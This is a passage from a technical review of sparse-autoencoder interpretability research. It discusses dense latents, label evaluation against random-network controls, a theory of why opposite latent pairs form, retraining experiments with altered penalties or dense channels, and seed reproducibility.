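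In a further control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's usual vector, so that the same word had a different vector each time it appeared. Scores fell almost to chance. Latents from the random networks also tended to fire on only one or a few distinct tokens, even in later layers, where the trained models' latents responded to a wider range. Random weights evidently preserve enough information about which word is present for an SAE to find it, so a label such as "the word *cat*" can be accurate even when the network has learned nothing about cats.

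Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model and restricted the SAE instead. In one version, every decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This version had an average score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary SAE. Some descriptions from the restricted SAEs were abstract, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

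This result is less damaging than it looks, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves a good deal of room for learning, and the encoder, which alone determines when a latent fires, was trained without constraint. The experiment does show that the score barely reflects the decoder direction, which researchers usually take as the model's variable. In a harsher test that fixed the encoder at random values, only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7, though that is still a lot of readable labels for randomly chosen directions.

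*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that latents that appear in only one training run score lower on average, but many still score well. A good score therefore does not show that a latent would reappear if the autoencoder were retrained.

### Descriptions from weights and effects

All of these tests assess descriptions of the text on which a latent fires. Some latents, such as the R latent that Sun and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B, are easier to describe by their effects on the model's output.

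Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, read such effects directly from the weights. They multiply a latent's encoder direction by the model's token embeddings to see which tokens would activate it. They then multiply its decoder direction by the matrix that produces the final next-token scores to see which tokens it promotes. By the second method, about a quarter of the latents in Gemma 2 2B and 9B had a coherent list of top tokens. That share depends on cutoffs, which they set at the median values for one layer of each model.

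They also tested the lists by removing latents from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, comparing latents that had coherent lists with similar latents that didn't. In 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer and model, removing the latent with the coherent list changed the score of its top token more.

The remaining latents may still affect the model's computation. Liu and Deng calculated how each decoder direction would affect the next layer's attention, which brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. In most layers of the Gemma models, latents without a coherent token list had a larger calculated influence on attention than those with one. A latent that affects attention could fire on thousands of unrelated words and promote none in particular, so there would be no theme in its text to describe. Some unlabelled dense latents may work this way, but Liu and Deng don't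 break down their main results by density, so we can't tell how many.

### Natural language autoencoders

A more radical alternative is to describe activations without a dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to turn an activation vector into a few paragraphs of English, and another to rebuild the vector from the text alone. The more accurate the reconstruction, the higher the reward for the description. In Anthropic's Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variance.

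Natural language autoencoders describe everything in one token's activation, and a dense latent is only one contributor to that activation. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) came closest to testing single directions. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, they added vectors for 58 known concepts to the activations of the open model Qwen3-8B and checked whether the descriptions named the concepts. The descriptions sometimes did, more reliably when the autoencoder read layer 12 or 18 than when it read layer 24, the layer it was trained on. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies the method to the difference between two activations. A researcher could feed in a dense latent's decoder direction in the same way, but the published tests concern known concepts and whole activations.

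A description is difficult to check without a known answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions contain false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, although the general theme is usually right. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that the usual checks cannot settle what a description means. For example, a description may attribute an activation to the model's belief that it is being tested, but an activation that only encoded benchmark formatting would respond to the same manipulations.

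A description may also omit a variable that is present. Bazzani and Mossing found that longer training improved reconstruction but made the descriptions worse at conveying when a book was written. They suggest that such details contribute too little to the reconstruction to be included.

### What a label is worth as evidence

A good label is evidence of a learned variable only to the extent that good labels are less common when there is no such variable. In the larger Pythia models, good labels were about as common for random networks as for trained ones, so a high score alone is very weak evidence. The evidence would be stronger if the label also distinguished the latent from its closest neighbours, stayed accurate on newly written text and had no equivalent in a random network.

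A missing label is weak evidence that a latent has no interpretable meaning, particularly if the latent is dense. A dense latent's strongest examples may be unrepresentative, its misses lower its score more than a rare latent's would, and it may act on the model's output or attention. The describing model may also fail to recognise a variable that is there. When Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B for the native language of people who had written essays in English, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essays. The activations held information that the model could not report when asked directly.

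## Theory: why a sparse dictionary splits one dense variable into two opposite latents

Dorrell's analysis of optimal dictionaries offers an explanation for why so many dense latents have a partner that points in the opposite direction, and it requires no facts about language models. If a dictionary can use only non-negative latents to represent a single number, the optimal solution is often one latent for values above a middle point and another for values below it.

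### The cost of representing one number

Dorrell starts from the original SAE recipe with an L1 penalty and makes one simplification. Instead of passing through a trained encoder, each data point simply gets whichever non-negative latent values minimise the loss, as if the SAE had an ideal encoder. With all decoder directions fixed at length 1, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\lVert Wz + b - x\rVert_2^2 + 2\lambda \lVert z\rVert_1\big], \qquad z \ge 0$$

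where the columns of $W$ are the decoder directions, $z$ holds the latent values and $b$ is the decoder bias.

If $x$ is a single number, a direction of length 1 can only be $+1$ or $-1$, so each latent either raises the reconstruction above the bias or lowers it. Suppose a data point lies at distance $r = |x - b|$ from the bias, and a latent with the right sign takes the value $z$. The loss for that point is $(r - z)^2 + 2\lambda z$. Increasing $z$ reduces the loss only while the remaining error, $r - z$, is larger than $\lambda$, so the best value is $z = r - \lambda$, or zero if $r$ is below $\lambda$. A point further than $\lambda$ from the bias therefore has a loss of $2\lambda r - \lambda^2$.

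Two latents are always enough to represent one scalar variable. The penalty depends only on the total activation, so splitting that activation between two latents that point the same way does not lower the penalty. Dorrell had wondered whether a cluster of extreme values might need its own latent, and this shows that it does not.

Two opposite latents should also never fire on the same point, because lowering both by the same amount would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction. In this analysis, pairs appear when optimisation succeeds, and their members never cancel, contrary to what Gao and colleagues guessed about GPT-2 small.

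### Why the bias moves to the median

As $\lambda$ shrinks, the $\lambda^2$ term becomes negligible and the loss approaches $2\lambda$ times the average distance between the data and the bias. The best bias therefore minimises this average distance. If 60 per cent of the values lie above the bias and 40 per cent below, raising the bias slightly moves it closer to more points than it moves away from, so the average distance falls. This continues until neither side has a majority, which happens at the median.

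The table shows three choices of bias for a variable that takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 equally often. All three can reconstruct the data exactly if we ignore shrinkage.

| Bias | Total activation at −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | Mean | Latents needed | Density of each latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.0 | 1 | 80% |
| −1 | 1, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.4 | 2 | 20% and 60% |
| 0 | 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 | 1.2 | 2 | 40% and 40% |

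The pair measured from the median costs 40 per cent less than the single latent measured from −2.

If the data are eight zeros, a 5 and a 10, the median is 0, which is also the lowest value, so a latent pointing downwards would have nothing to represent. One latent can reconstruct all ten points with a mean activation of 1.5, firing on 20 per cent of them. Raising the bias to 1 would increase the total mean activation to 2.1 and require a second latent for the eight zeros.

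One latent is therefore enough when a variable takes its minimum value on more than half of the data. The same threshold appears when $\lambda$ is small but not zero. Let $q$ be the share of points at the minimum. With a single latent, shrinkage leaves every other point's reconstruction too low by $\lambda$. The best bias makes the errors average to zero, so it must sit above the minimum by

$$\lambda\,\frac{1-q}{q}$$

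A second latent lowers the loss only if this error is larger than $\lambda$, which happens when $q$ is below one half. For the eight zeros, $q = 0.8$ and the error is a quarter of $\lambda$. For the five evenly spaced values, $q = 0.2$ and the error is four times $\lambda$, so a second latent lowers the loss.

Dorrell checked the result by using gradient descent to fit ten non-negative latents to a single number. Only two ended up with non-zero activity, and their values matched the predicted formula. This supports the mathematics but does not show how well the idealised problem describes SAEs trained on language models.

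### Latents that fire on more than half of tokens

The theory predicts that no latent fires on more than half of the data. In a pair, each latent fires on one side of the median, and at most half of the values can lie on each side. A single latent fires on less than half, because more than half of the data must be at the minimum.

The two context-position latents in GPT-2 small, with densities of about 40 and 35 per cent, fit this prediction. They look like two sides of one position variable, although Gao and colleagues give other latents as their examples of opposite pairs.

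Dorrell also cites Sun and colleagues as finding that dense latents never fire on more than half of the data. Their paper is less definite, describing dense latents as active on 10 to 50 per cent of tokens in one place and on more than 10 per cent or even 50 per cent in another. In Zhang and Wang's survey, the median dictionary contains a few latents that fire on over 90 per cent of tokens, which clearly contradicts a general ceiling of 50 per cent.

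The restriction to one dimension is probably not the main reason for the mismatch. Suppose a latent fires on 90 per cent of tokens in a space with any number of dimensions. We could move the bias a small distance $\delta$ along the latent's direction, lower the latent by $\delta$ wherever it fires, and use a spare latent with the opposite direction to correct the other 10 per cent of tokens. The reconstruction would be unchanged, but the mean total activation would fall by $0.9\delta - 0.1\delta = 0.8\delta$. With an L1 penalty, an ideal encoder and a latent to spare, an optimal dictionary would therefore not contain a latent this dense.

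The L1 assumption fails for many of the surveyed dictionaries, because TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs limit or penalise the number of active latents, regardless of their strength. By that measure, the single latent and the median pair in the table are equally good, since each has one active latent on four of the five points. The pair does better when values bunch in the middle. For the values −5, 0, 0, 0 and 5, a single latent measured from −5 fires on four points, while a pair measured from 0 fires on only two. For an evenly spread variable, these methods might learn one latent that is almost always active.

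This can't be the whole explanation, because ReLU and Gated SAEs use L1-type penalties, yet the median density of their densest latent in the survey was at least 99 per cent. The encoder may be responsible. In one dimension, a linear map followed by ReLU can compute the ideal latent values, so Dorrell's result also covers ordinary SAEs. In many dimensions, the spare latent in the argument above would have to take the value $\delta$ on every token where the first latent is off. A real encoder's raw score varies across those tokens for unrelated reasons, so the correction would be too large on some and too small on others. The saving is also proportional to $\lambda$, so a very weak penalty creates little pressure during training to achieve it.

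Some trained dictionaries come close to the theoretical optimum. Dorrell examined an L1-trained SAE with 24,576 latents on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. At an optimum, the reconstruction should fall short by $\lambda$ along the direction of each active latent. The penalty corresponded to a typical $\lambda$ of 2.32, and the median measured shortfall was 2.38. The theory also implies that no latent should fire only when some other latent is active, and a check of 14 million pairs found no violations. This check is lenient, because a pair can pass if the first latent fires without the second on a single token.

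Near-constant firing can also be a sign that a dictionary fits its input badly, so it need not reflect a variable that is nearly always present. When Dorrell applied the same SAE unchanged to layer 10, a latent that had fired on 1 to 3 per cent of tokens fired on 84 to 99 per cent, depending on position. This is an extreme case, because the SAE could no longer reconstruct the activations at that layer.

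### Two rare variables on one axis

Opposite directions can also come from the network the SAE analyses. In the toy models of superposition, for example, pairs of separate rare variables shared an axis. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, examined what an SAE does with such pairs.

The toy network had to store 32 variables in eight dimensions. Each variable was absent 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and some mattered more to the training loss. The network dropped the ten least important variables and kept 22. Two of these, variables 1 and 8, had nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.9998. Because the variables were independent, their shared axis reflects the network's shortage of dimensions.

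Bal then trained a TopK SAE with 128 latents, four active at a time, and matched each variable to the latent with the closest decoder direction. Variables 1 and 8 matched the same latent. It fired on every test input that contained only variable 1, and on none of the 500 that contained only variable 8. But when Bal set the latent to a negative value, the output for variable 8 rose by about 310 times the average change in the other outputs. The axis therefore carried both variables, and the network's output stage could separate them.

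Bal concludes that the SAE learned one latent for each shared axis, but Dorrell's analysis predicts two, because the values along the axis have a median of zero and data on both sides of it: they are usually zero and occasionally positive or negative. The matching procedure could explain the disagreement. It ignored signs and kept only the closest latent, so it could have missed a second latent pointing towards variable 8, and Bal does not report looking for one. The dictionary had 128 latents for 22 variables, so it had room for a second latent on each axis.

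The experiment shows that, at least in a toy model, opposite directions can come from how the network itself stores information. A smaller test on GPT-2 small did not establish how common this is in language models. Bal matched 83 concepts to latents in a published SAE, and seven matches passed a fairly loose similarity threshold. One of the seven latents never fired when its concept was present, but Bal could not determine why.

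### Telling the two accounts apart

An opposite pair could thus be a single variable that the SAE has split, or two variables that the language model has stored on one axis. Both accounts predict that the two latents never fire together, because a point has only one coordinate on an axis and cannot be on both sides of the bias at once. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper by Sun and colleagues (2025), reports that most dense latents have an opposite partner with which they never fire together, but this result does not distinguish between the two accounts.

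The share of tokens on which both latents are inactive is more informative. If two independent variables are each present on 5 per cent of tokens, both are absent on about 90 per cent. If the latents represent one dense variable split at its median, both are inactive only when the value is close to the median. Two latents with densities of 40 and 35 per cent that never fire together are both inactive on 25 per cent of tokens, which looks much more like one split variable.

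Dense pairs are also more likely to represent a single variable, because two independent variables that share an axis would cancel each other too often if both were common. Sparse pairs are harder to classify, because a single variable that is usually neutral would produce the same densities as two rare variables.

For sparse pairs, researchers could check whether the properties behind the two latents occur together in text. Independent properties should sometimes occur together, and when they do, both latents should be weak or inactive. Opposite ends of one scale, such as early and late in a context, can never both apply to the same token.

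This check requires good descriptions of both latents, but Gao and colleagues found that the less dense member of a pair always seemed uninterpretable. That may be unsurprising if the pair is a split variable. The opposite of a latent for repetitive text would fire on text that is less repetitive than the median, and such passages need not share a theme.

### A real variable with an imposed split

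Dorrell's result holds for any list of numbers, including random noise. The same objective would also split a variable that the language model relies on, so we can't tell from an opposite pair whether the model uses the line between them. The second latent is necessary because latents can't be negative, and Dorrell notes that the pairs disappear when negative values are allowed.

The point at which one latent stops firing and the other starts may also depend on the SAE's training data. Suppose a language model represents position with a number that rises steadily through the context. The best split would be at about token 512 for an SAE trained on contexts of 1,024 tokens, and at about token 32 for one trained on contexts of 64 tokens. A latent labelled "late in the context" would then start firing at a point that has no special role in the language model.

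The line that an opposite pair lies along may not match a single variable. Suppose two independent variables are each either −1 or 1 and are stored at right angles. A dictionary with one opposite pair for each variable needs four latents, and every data point has a total activation of 2. A dictionary with four latents along the diagonals, one for each combination of values, has a total activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so its L1 penalty is lower. The diagonal latents also form two opposite pairs, but each pair mixes both variables. Someone labelling them would describe combinations, even if the language model only used the two variables separately.

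## Retraining with the data, sign rule or penalty changed

Sun and colleagues removed the directions that dense latents occupied from Gemma 2 2B's activations and trained a new SAE on the remainder. Almost no dense latents formed, which suggests that they don't come only from the way SAEs learn. Other experiments keep the activations and change the SAE by letting latents take negative values, penalising frequent firing or giving dense content a separate channel. All of these changes affect how many dense latents a dictionary has, but for very different reasons.

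### Removing the dense subspace

Sun and colleagues worked on layer 25, the model's last. They trained a TopK SAE on a billion tokens of web text and identified the subspace that its dense latents span. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning this subspace, removing it turns each activation $x$ into

$$x' = x - QQ^{\top}x$$

where $QQ^{\top}x$ is the part of $x$ that lies inside the subspace. A second SAE then learned a dictionary from the altered activations. As a control, they picked an equally large set of non-dense latents, removed the subspace of those latents from the original activations and trained a third SAE.

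In the toy dictionary with latents $(1, 0)$, $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the opposite pair lies along the first axis. Removing that axis from the activation $(-2,\ 0.3)$ leaves $(0,\ 0.3)$, and an opposite pair would no longer improve the reconstruction. Removing the third latent's direction instead leaves $(-2,\ 0)$, which still requires the latent $(-1, 0)$.

The team ran all three conditions with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents and measured densities on 100 million tokens from a different collection of web text. At both sizes, dense latents nearly vanished only when their own subspace was missing. The earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that no new dense latents formed in that case, while the full paper reports "virtually no" new ones.

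Lower overall activity can't explain this. A TopK SAE activates $k$ latents on each token, so if $k$ is the same, the densities add up to the same total in every condition. Without dense latents, rarer ones must account for all $k$ activations. Unfinished training is also unlikely to be the explanation, since the number of dense latents had levelled off early.

### What the removal does and does not establish

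The result is strong evidence against one kind of artifact, in which a flaw in the optimisation makes some latents fire too often regardless of the input. If that were the cause, the SAE trained on the altered activations should have had the same flaw and formed new dense latents in other directions.

But the dense subspace could be present in the activations without mattering to the language model. Suppose someone added random noise to every activation along a direction that later layers ignore. By Dorrell's result, an optimal dictionary would typically represent this noise with two opposite dense latents. Removing that direction from the activations would eliminate both latents, as in the experiment.

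The experiment also doesn't show that any individual dense latent matches a variable of the model, because the removal depends only on the subspace the latents span. Rotating two perpendicular latents by 45 degrees within their plane leaves $QQ^{\top}$ unchanged, so the result would be the same whether the two latents matched two variables or mixed them together.

The control is weaker than it looks because it matches the number of latents removed but not the variance removed with them. A latent active on 20 per cent of tokens will usually account for far more variance than one active on 0.1 per cent, so removing the directions of rare latents may leave the activations almost intact. A harder test would remove directions that carry as much variance as the dense subspace but have no dense latents, if any exist.

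Sun and colleagues have some evidence that dense latents don't simply follow variance. They compared them with the principal components, which are the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. One pair of opposite latents consistently lay close to the first component, with a cosine similarity above 0.75. None of the other dense latents had a large share of its length in the first five components combined. At layer 12, changing the L0 or the dictionary size neither removed the latents aligned with the first component nor added many more. But five components are few in a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions, so the dense subspace could still lie mostly within the first fifty or hundred.

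Training settings also matter: Gao and colleagues found that looser sparsity budgets produced many more dense latents in GPT-2 small. The activations must contain something that dense latents can usefully reconstruct, but the budget affects how many form. Layer 25 is also an unusual place for the removal test, because its dense subspace differs sharply from those of the middle layers.

### Letting latents take negative values

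Most latents with densities above 30 per cent score over 0.9 on antipodality, which Sun and colleagues use to measure opposite partners. The score is the cosine similarity between two latents' encoder directions multiplied by that between their decoder directions. Neither similarity can exceed 1 in magnitude, so both must exceed 0.9 in magnitude. In an opposite pair, the encoder directions are therefore at least 154 degrees apart, and so are the decoder directions. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 in magnitude, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

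Sun and colleagues also found the pattern across two training methods. It appears in a JumpReLU dictionary for layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B, and in TopK dictionaries for layer 25 of the same model and layer 11 of GPT-2 small. Both methods forbid negative latent values, and this rule causes the pairs according to Dorrell's theory.

Zhu and colleagues show how to change only that rule. They treat the encoder as one step in solving an optimisation problem with a reconstruction error and a penalty. For TopK, the penalty allows at most $k$ non-zero values and requires all of them to be non-negative. Dropping the non-negativity requirement gives AbsTopK.

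Dorrell reports that Sun and colleagues trained dictionaries with this rule, called AbsoluteTopK, and that the opposite pairs disappeared. This is good evidence that the ban on negative values causes the split into two latents. Presumably the line in the activations remains, and one signed latent now covers both directions along it.

A signed latent will usually be denser than either of the two latents it replaces. GPT-2 small's two position latents are active on about 40 and 35 per cent of tokens. If they never fire together, a single signed latent would be active on about 75 per cent. This would reduce the number of dense latents from two to one without changing the language model or the information the dictionary represents.

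The sign test also does not determine whether a line carries one variable or two. A single signed latent seems natural for a two-sided variable, but it would just as readily merge two unrelated rare variables that share a line. A pair of non-negative latents describes those variables more accurately.

### Why an L0 penalty allows dense latents

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to remove dense latents by changing the sparsity penalty. They started from the observation that the L0 penalty in JumpReLU SAEs depends only on the average density. If latent $i$ has density $p_i$ on a batch of tokens, the penalty averages

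$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i = \lambda M \bar{p}$$

where $M$ is the number of latents and $\bar{p}$ is their mean density. How the densities spread around that mean makes no difference. Much the same holds for TopK, where $k$ fixes the mean.

Consider two dictionaries of 100,000 latents. One has fifty latents with a density of 40 per cent, and the rest have a density of about 0.04 per cent. In the other, every latent has a density of 0.06 per cent. Both activate 60 latents on an average token, so their L0 penalties are the same:

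| | Fifty dense latents | No dense latents |
|---|---|---|
| Active dense latents per token | 50 × 0.4 = 20 | 0 |
| Other active latents per token | 40 | 60 |
| L0 | 60 | 60 |
| L0 penalty | 60λ | 60λ |
| Quadratic-frequency penalty, $p_0 = 0.1$ | 140λ | 60λ |

With equal L0 penalties, the loss is lower for whichever dictionary reconstructs the activations better. (The last row anticipates the modified penalty.)

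Zhu and colleagues' formulation can be used to work out when a latent will be dense. If the loss is half the squared error plus $\lambda$ for each active latent, and a latent's decoder direction has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others, then activating that latent at $z$ reduces the error term by $z^2/2$ and adds $\lambda$ to the penalty. This lowers the loss when $z > \sqrt{2\lambda}$, which is also the JumpReLU threshold in their derivation.

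Suppose the activations follow a bell curve along this direction, centred on the decoder bias. If the standard deviation is four times the threshold, the latent fires on 40 per cent of tokens and its opposite on another 40 per cent. If it is half the threshold, each fires on about 2 per cent. In this idealised case, a direction with enough variance gets dense latents no matter what it represents.

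### The quadratic-frequency penalty

Smith and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of each latent's density. Up to a constant factor that $p_0$ can absorb, the new penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

The constant $p_0$ is the density at which the added term equals the original one. The penalty is almost the same as L0 for latents much rarer than $p_0$, and grows roughly with the square of the density for much denser ones. This is why the dictionary with fifty dense latents has a penalty of 140λ when $p_0 = 0.1$, while the other stays close to 60λ.

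Penalising $p_i^2$ alone would be simpler, but at a fixed L0, minimising the sum of squared densities is the same as minimising their variance. Smith and colleagues explain that this produces a dictionary in which all densities are close to the mean, with no very frequent or very rare latents. Keeping the linear term leaves the lower end of the distribution much as it is in a standard dictionary.

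They tested the penalty on their 131,000-latent dictionaries for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. These dictionaries were trained from scratch on instruction-tuning data. They tried two values of $p_0$, aiming to suppress latents that fire on more than about 10 per cent of tokens, and compared the results with standard JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs.

The penalty largely eliminated high-frequency latents, as intended, and had little visible effect on the rest of the frequency distribution. At a given L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with standard JumpReLU but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had warned that JumpReLU might lose its reconstruction advantage if it could not use very dense latents, but these results suggest it loses only part of that advantage.

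The interpretability results were less clear. When latents were weighted equally, the JumpReLU variants scored slightly below Gated and TopK SAEs. When latents were weighted by density, the new penalty tended to beat standard JumpReLU, though Gated SAEs did best at low L0. Once L0 was high enough, the density-weighted score rose with L0 for the new penalty but fell for the other methods. Smith and colleagues had no good explanation for the rise.

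### Whether the penalty removes dense variables or hides them

Since reconstruction worsened only slightly, most of what the dense latents contributed must still be in the dictionary, probably in rarer latents. Higher thresholds could account for some of the drop in density. Under the new penalty, the weight on additional activations of latent $i$ rises from $\lambda$ to $\lambda(1 + 2p_i/p_0)$, which is nine times as much at a density of 40 per cent with $p_0 = 0.1$. But in the bell-curve example, if only the threshold could change, the latent's density would settle at about 27 per cent, which is still dense. Even with $p_0 = 0.01$, it would settle at about 11 per cent.

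Splitting the latent is more effective. Suppose several latents replace one that has a density of 40 per cent. They all have its decoder direction, and exactly one of them fires whenever the original would have. The reconstruction and L0 stay the same, but the new penalty falls:

| Number of latents | Density of each | Contribution to L0 | Penalty, $p_0 = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.4 | 2.00λ |
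| 4 | 10% | 0.4 | 0.80λ |
| 10 | 4% | 0.4 | 0.56λ |
| 40 | 1% | 0.4 | 0.44λ |

Splitting the latent into ten avoids 90 per cent of the added cost, and the dictionary still reconstructs exactly the same thing.

Smith and colleagues themselves worried that the penalty might turn each dense latent into several rarer ones that were just as hard to interpret, "effectively sweeping the problem under the rug", and noted that Gated SAEs might do the same. Their weighted scores are some evidence against this kind of splitting. If a latent splits into pieces that score as badly as the original, the weighted average doesn't change, because the densities of the pieces add up to the original density. An improvement therefore suggests that activity has moved to latents with better descriptions.

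However, latents that are easier to describe may not be better. A commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues pointed out that dense latents could be axes of a dense subspace, or of a common variable with several dimensions. Such latents would fire often and look uninterpretable at first glance. Splitting them could raise the interpretability scores while taking the dictionary further from what the model represents. For example, one latent for "late in the context" might become separate latents for late in a recipe, a news story and a computer program. Each would be easier to describe, but someone reading the labels could miss that the model has a single running measure of position.

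The same reader called the penalty ad hoc because the ordinary sparsity penalty at least relates to how briefly one can describe the activations, while it was unclear why the spread of densities should matter. The researchers agreed that something pathological was plausible and said they had shared the method as an idea for others to develop. They also argued that ad hoc training methods are acceptable in machine learning as long as the evaluation measures what people care about. The reader accepted this but doubted that automated interpretation scores reliably measure that.

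Sun and colleagues later presented their findings as a challenge to penalties of this kind. The removal experiment partly supports them. A penalty on the SAE can't remove a dense subspace from the language model. But that would also be true if the subspace contained only noise, and then a dictionary that left it out would be no worse.

Researchers could test directly for splitting by adding up the values of the rarer latents that point along an old dense latent's direction and checking whether the sum reproduces that latent's activity. To test for lost information, they could train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recover a known variable such as position from each dictionary's reconstructions.

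Elsewhere in the same research update, Smith and colleagues used such probes to detect harmful requests from the reconstructions of existing Gemma Scope dictionaries. These probes scored 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations for familiar kinds of prompt, and 0.048 lower for unfamiliar kinds, where a perfect score is 1. A dictionary can thus lose useful information with little effect on its score in an easy test. The team had not tried the quadratic-frequency dictionaries on probing or steering, and were unsure whether anyone should aim to remove dense latents.

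### A separate channel for dense content

Sun and colleagues suggested that SAEs could set aside capacity for dense subspaces. Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, tried a design of this kind. They added a small linear channel in parallel with the SAE, so that the full reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = UVx + \hat{x}_{\text{SAE}}$$

$V$ compresses the activation to 24 numbers and $U$ expands them back to full size. The 24 numbers can be positive or negative, and they can all be non-zero on every token without counting towards L0.

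At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the extra channel reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84 per cent. Deng and colleagues tested it with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. At the same sparsity, small sets of latents in both became better at predicting known properties of the text. Scores also improved on a test that intervenes on the latents tied to a chosen property.

This experiment complements the removal test because it leaves the activations intact, and it extends the evidence to a middle layer. Most of the dense latents disappeared when the channel could do the same job, which suggests that they served to reconstruct a small, almost always active part of the residual stream. That part must be quite compact, because the channel has only about 1 per cent as many dimensions as the residual stream. Even in the best case, about a sixth of the dense latents remained.

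Deng and colleagues then removed from the language model's activations the part that the channel had absorbed. The model's cross-entropy, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose to 7.5 times its normal value. The absorbed part consists largely of the top principal components and a few dimensions with unusually large values. Removing the top 24 principal components, which span almost the same subspace, raised cross-entropy to only 2.8 times its normal value. Small differences in direction evidently matter a lot, and variance alone doesn't explain the increase.

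An increase this large is hard to interpret. If the intact model had a cross-entropy of 2 nats per token, a plausible value for its size, the damaged model would have 15. Guessing uniformly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would give about 12.5. A model that had lost information but otherwise worked normally should not do worse than that, so the removal probably also gives later layers inputs far outside their usual range. Later layers clearly depend on this part of the activations, but the rise in cross-entropy alone does not show which variables that part contains.

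Some of the absorbed content concerns topic. Removing the absorbed part reduced topic classification accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many academic subjects, from 98.7 per cent to chance. Removing 2,048 sparse latents associated with topics had almost no effect. Removing the 787 latents that aligned best with the absorbed part raised cross-entropy only 2.9-fold. Sparse dictionaries seem to spread this content over so many latents that much of it remains after hundreds are deleted. A penalty that replaces each dense latent with many rarer ones could spread it further.

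The extra channel avoids forcing dense content into sparse latents, but its 24 numbers have no individual meaning. For any invertible 24 × 24 matrix $R$,

$$UV = (UR)(R^{-1}V)$$

so infinitely many sets of 24 numbers give exactly the same reconstruction. The design finds a subspace that the language model needs, and researchers still have to work out which directions within it, if any, the model uses as separate variables.

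## Retraining with only the random seed changed

Like the 24 numbers in Deng and colleagues' linear channel, ordinary dense latents may be one of many equally good ways to divide up a subspace. Researchers can check this by training the same SAE several times on the same activations, changing only the random seed, which sets the dictionary's starting weights. A latent that returns in every run is more likely to reflect the language model than one that appears in only one run, which depends at least partly on those arbitrary starting weights.

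Whether a latent returns under a new seed doesn't show for certain whether it reflects real content. By-products of the training objective can also return, because all the runs share that objective. A latent may also fail to return because the next run split the same real content differently among its latents.

*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that the subspace dense latents span is robust to a change of seed, while the individual latents are not. This fits Sun and colleagues' warning that dense latents may not line up with the model's own variables.

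Separately trained dictionaries for different layers of Gemma 2 2B had similar dense subspaces. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that Google DeepMind used the same seed for every Gemma Scope SAE, so shared starting weights could explain part of the similarity. The workshop result also helps here, because shared starting weights are less of a concern if the dense subspace persists when the seed changes.

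### Two sets of axes for one plane

Suppose a language model stores two dense variables at right angles, and each can be positive or negative. Together they place every token at a point in a plane. One run learns latents along $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, plus their opposites. Another learns $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$, plus their opposites, which are the same axes turned by about 37 degrees. Both dictionaries reconstruct every point exactly:

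| Point | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) | 2.2 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.4 × (0.6, −0.8) |
| (2, 0) | 2 × (1, 0) | 1.6 × (0.8, 0.6) + 1.2 × (0.6, −0.8) |

The point $(2, 1)$ needs two active latents in either dictionary, so neither dictionary gives a TopK SAE an advantage. If both variables are non-zero on nearly every token, most points are like this one, and the SAE's starting weights can determine which dictionary it learns. Each latent in the second dictionary responds to a mixture of the two variables.

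Representing the point $(2, 0)$ takes one latent in the first dictionary and two in the second. Rare variables produce many such points, because one is usually absent when the other is present. Limiting the number of active latents therefore favours the model's own axes for rare variables, but does little to determine the axes for dense ones.

An L1 penalty does distinguish the dictionaries at $(2, 1)$, because the total activation is 3 in the first and 2.6 in the second. Unless the cloud of points is nearly round, some orientation has the lowest average total activation, and every run should tend towards it. That should make L1-trained dictionaries more reproducible, though that orientation may still mix the model's variables.

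### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2 small

The largest test of seed dependence comes from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2 small, each with 16,384 latents, 64 active per token. All runs used the same training data in the same order.

The researchers took one SAE as the reference and looked for each of its latents in the other 95. They counted a latent as present in another run if any decoder direction there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. The reappearance rate is the share of the other runs in which this happens:

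$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(d_i^{(0)}, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}$$

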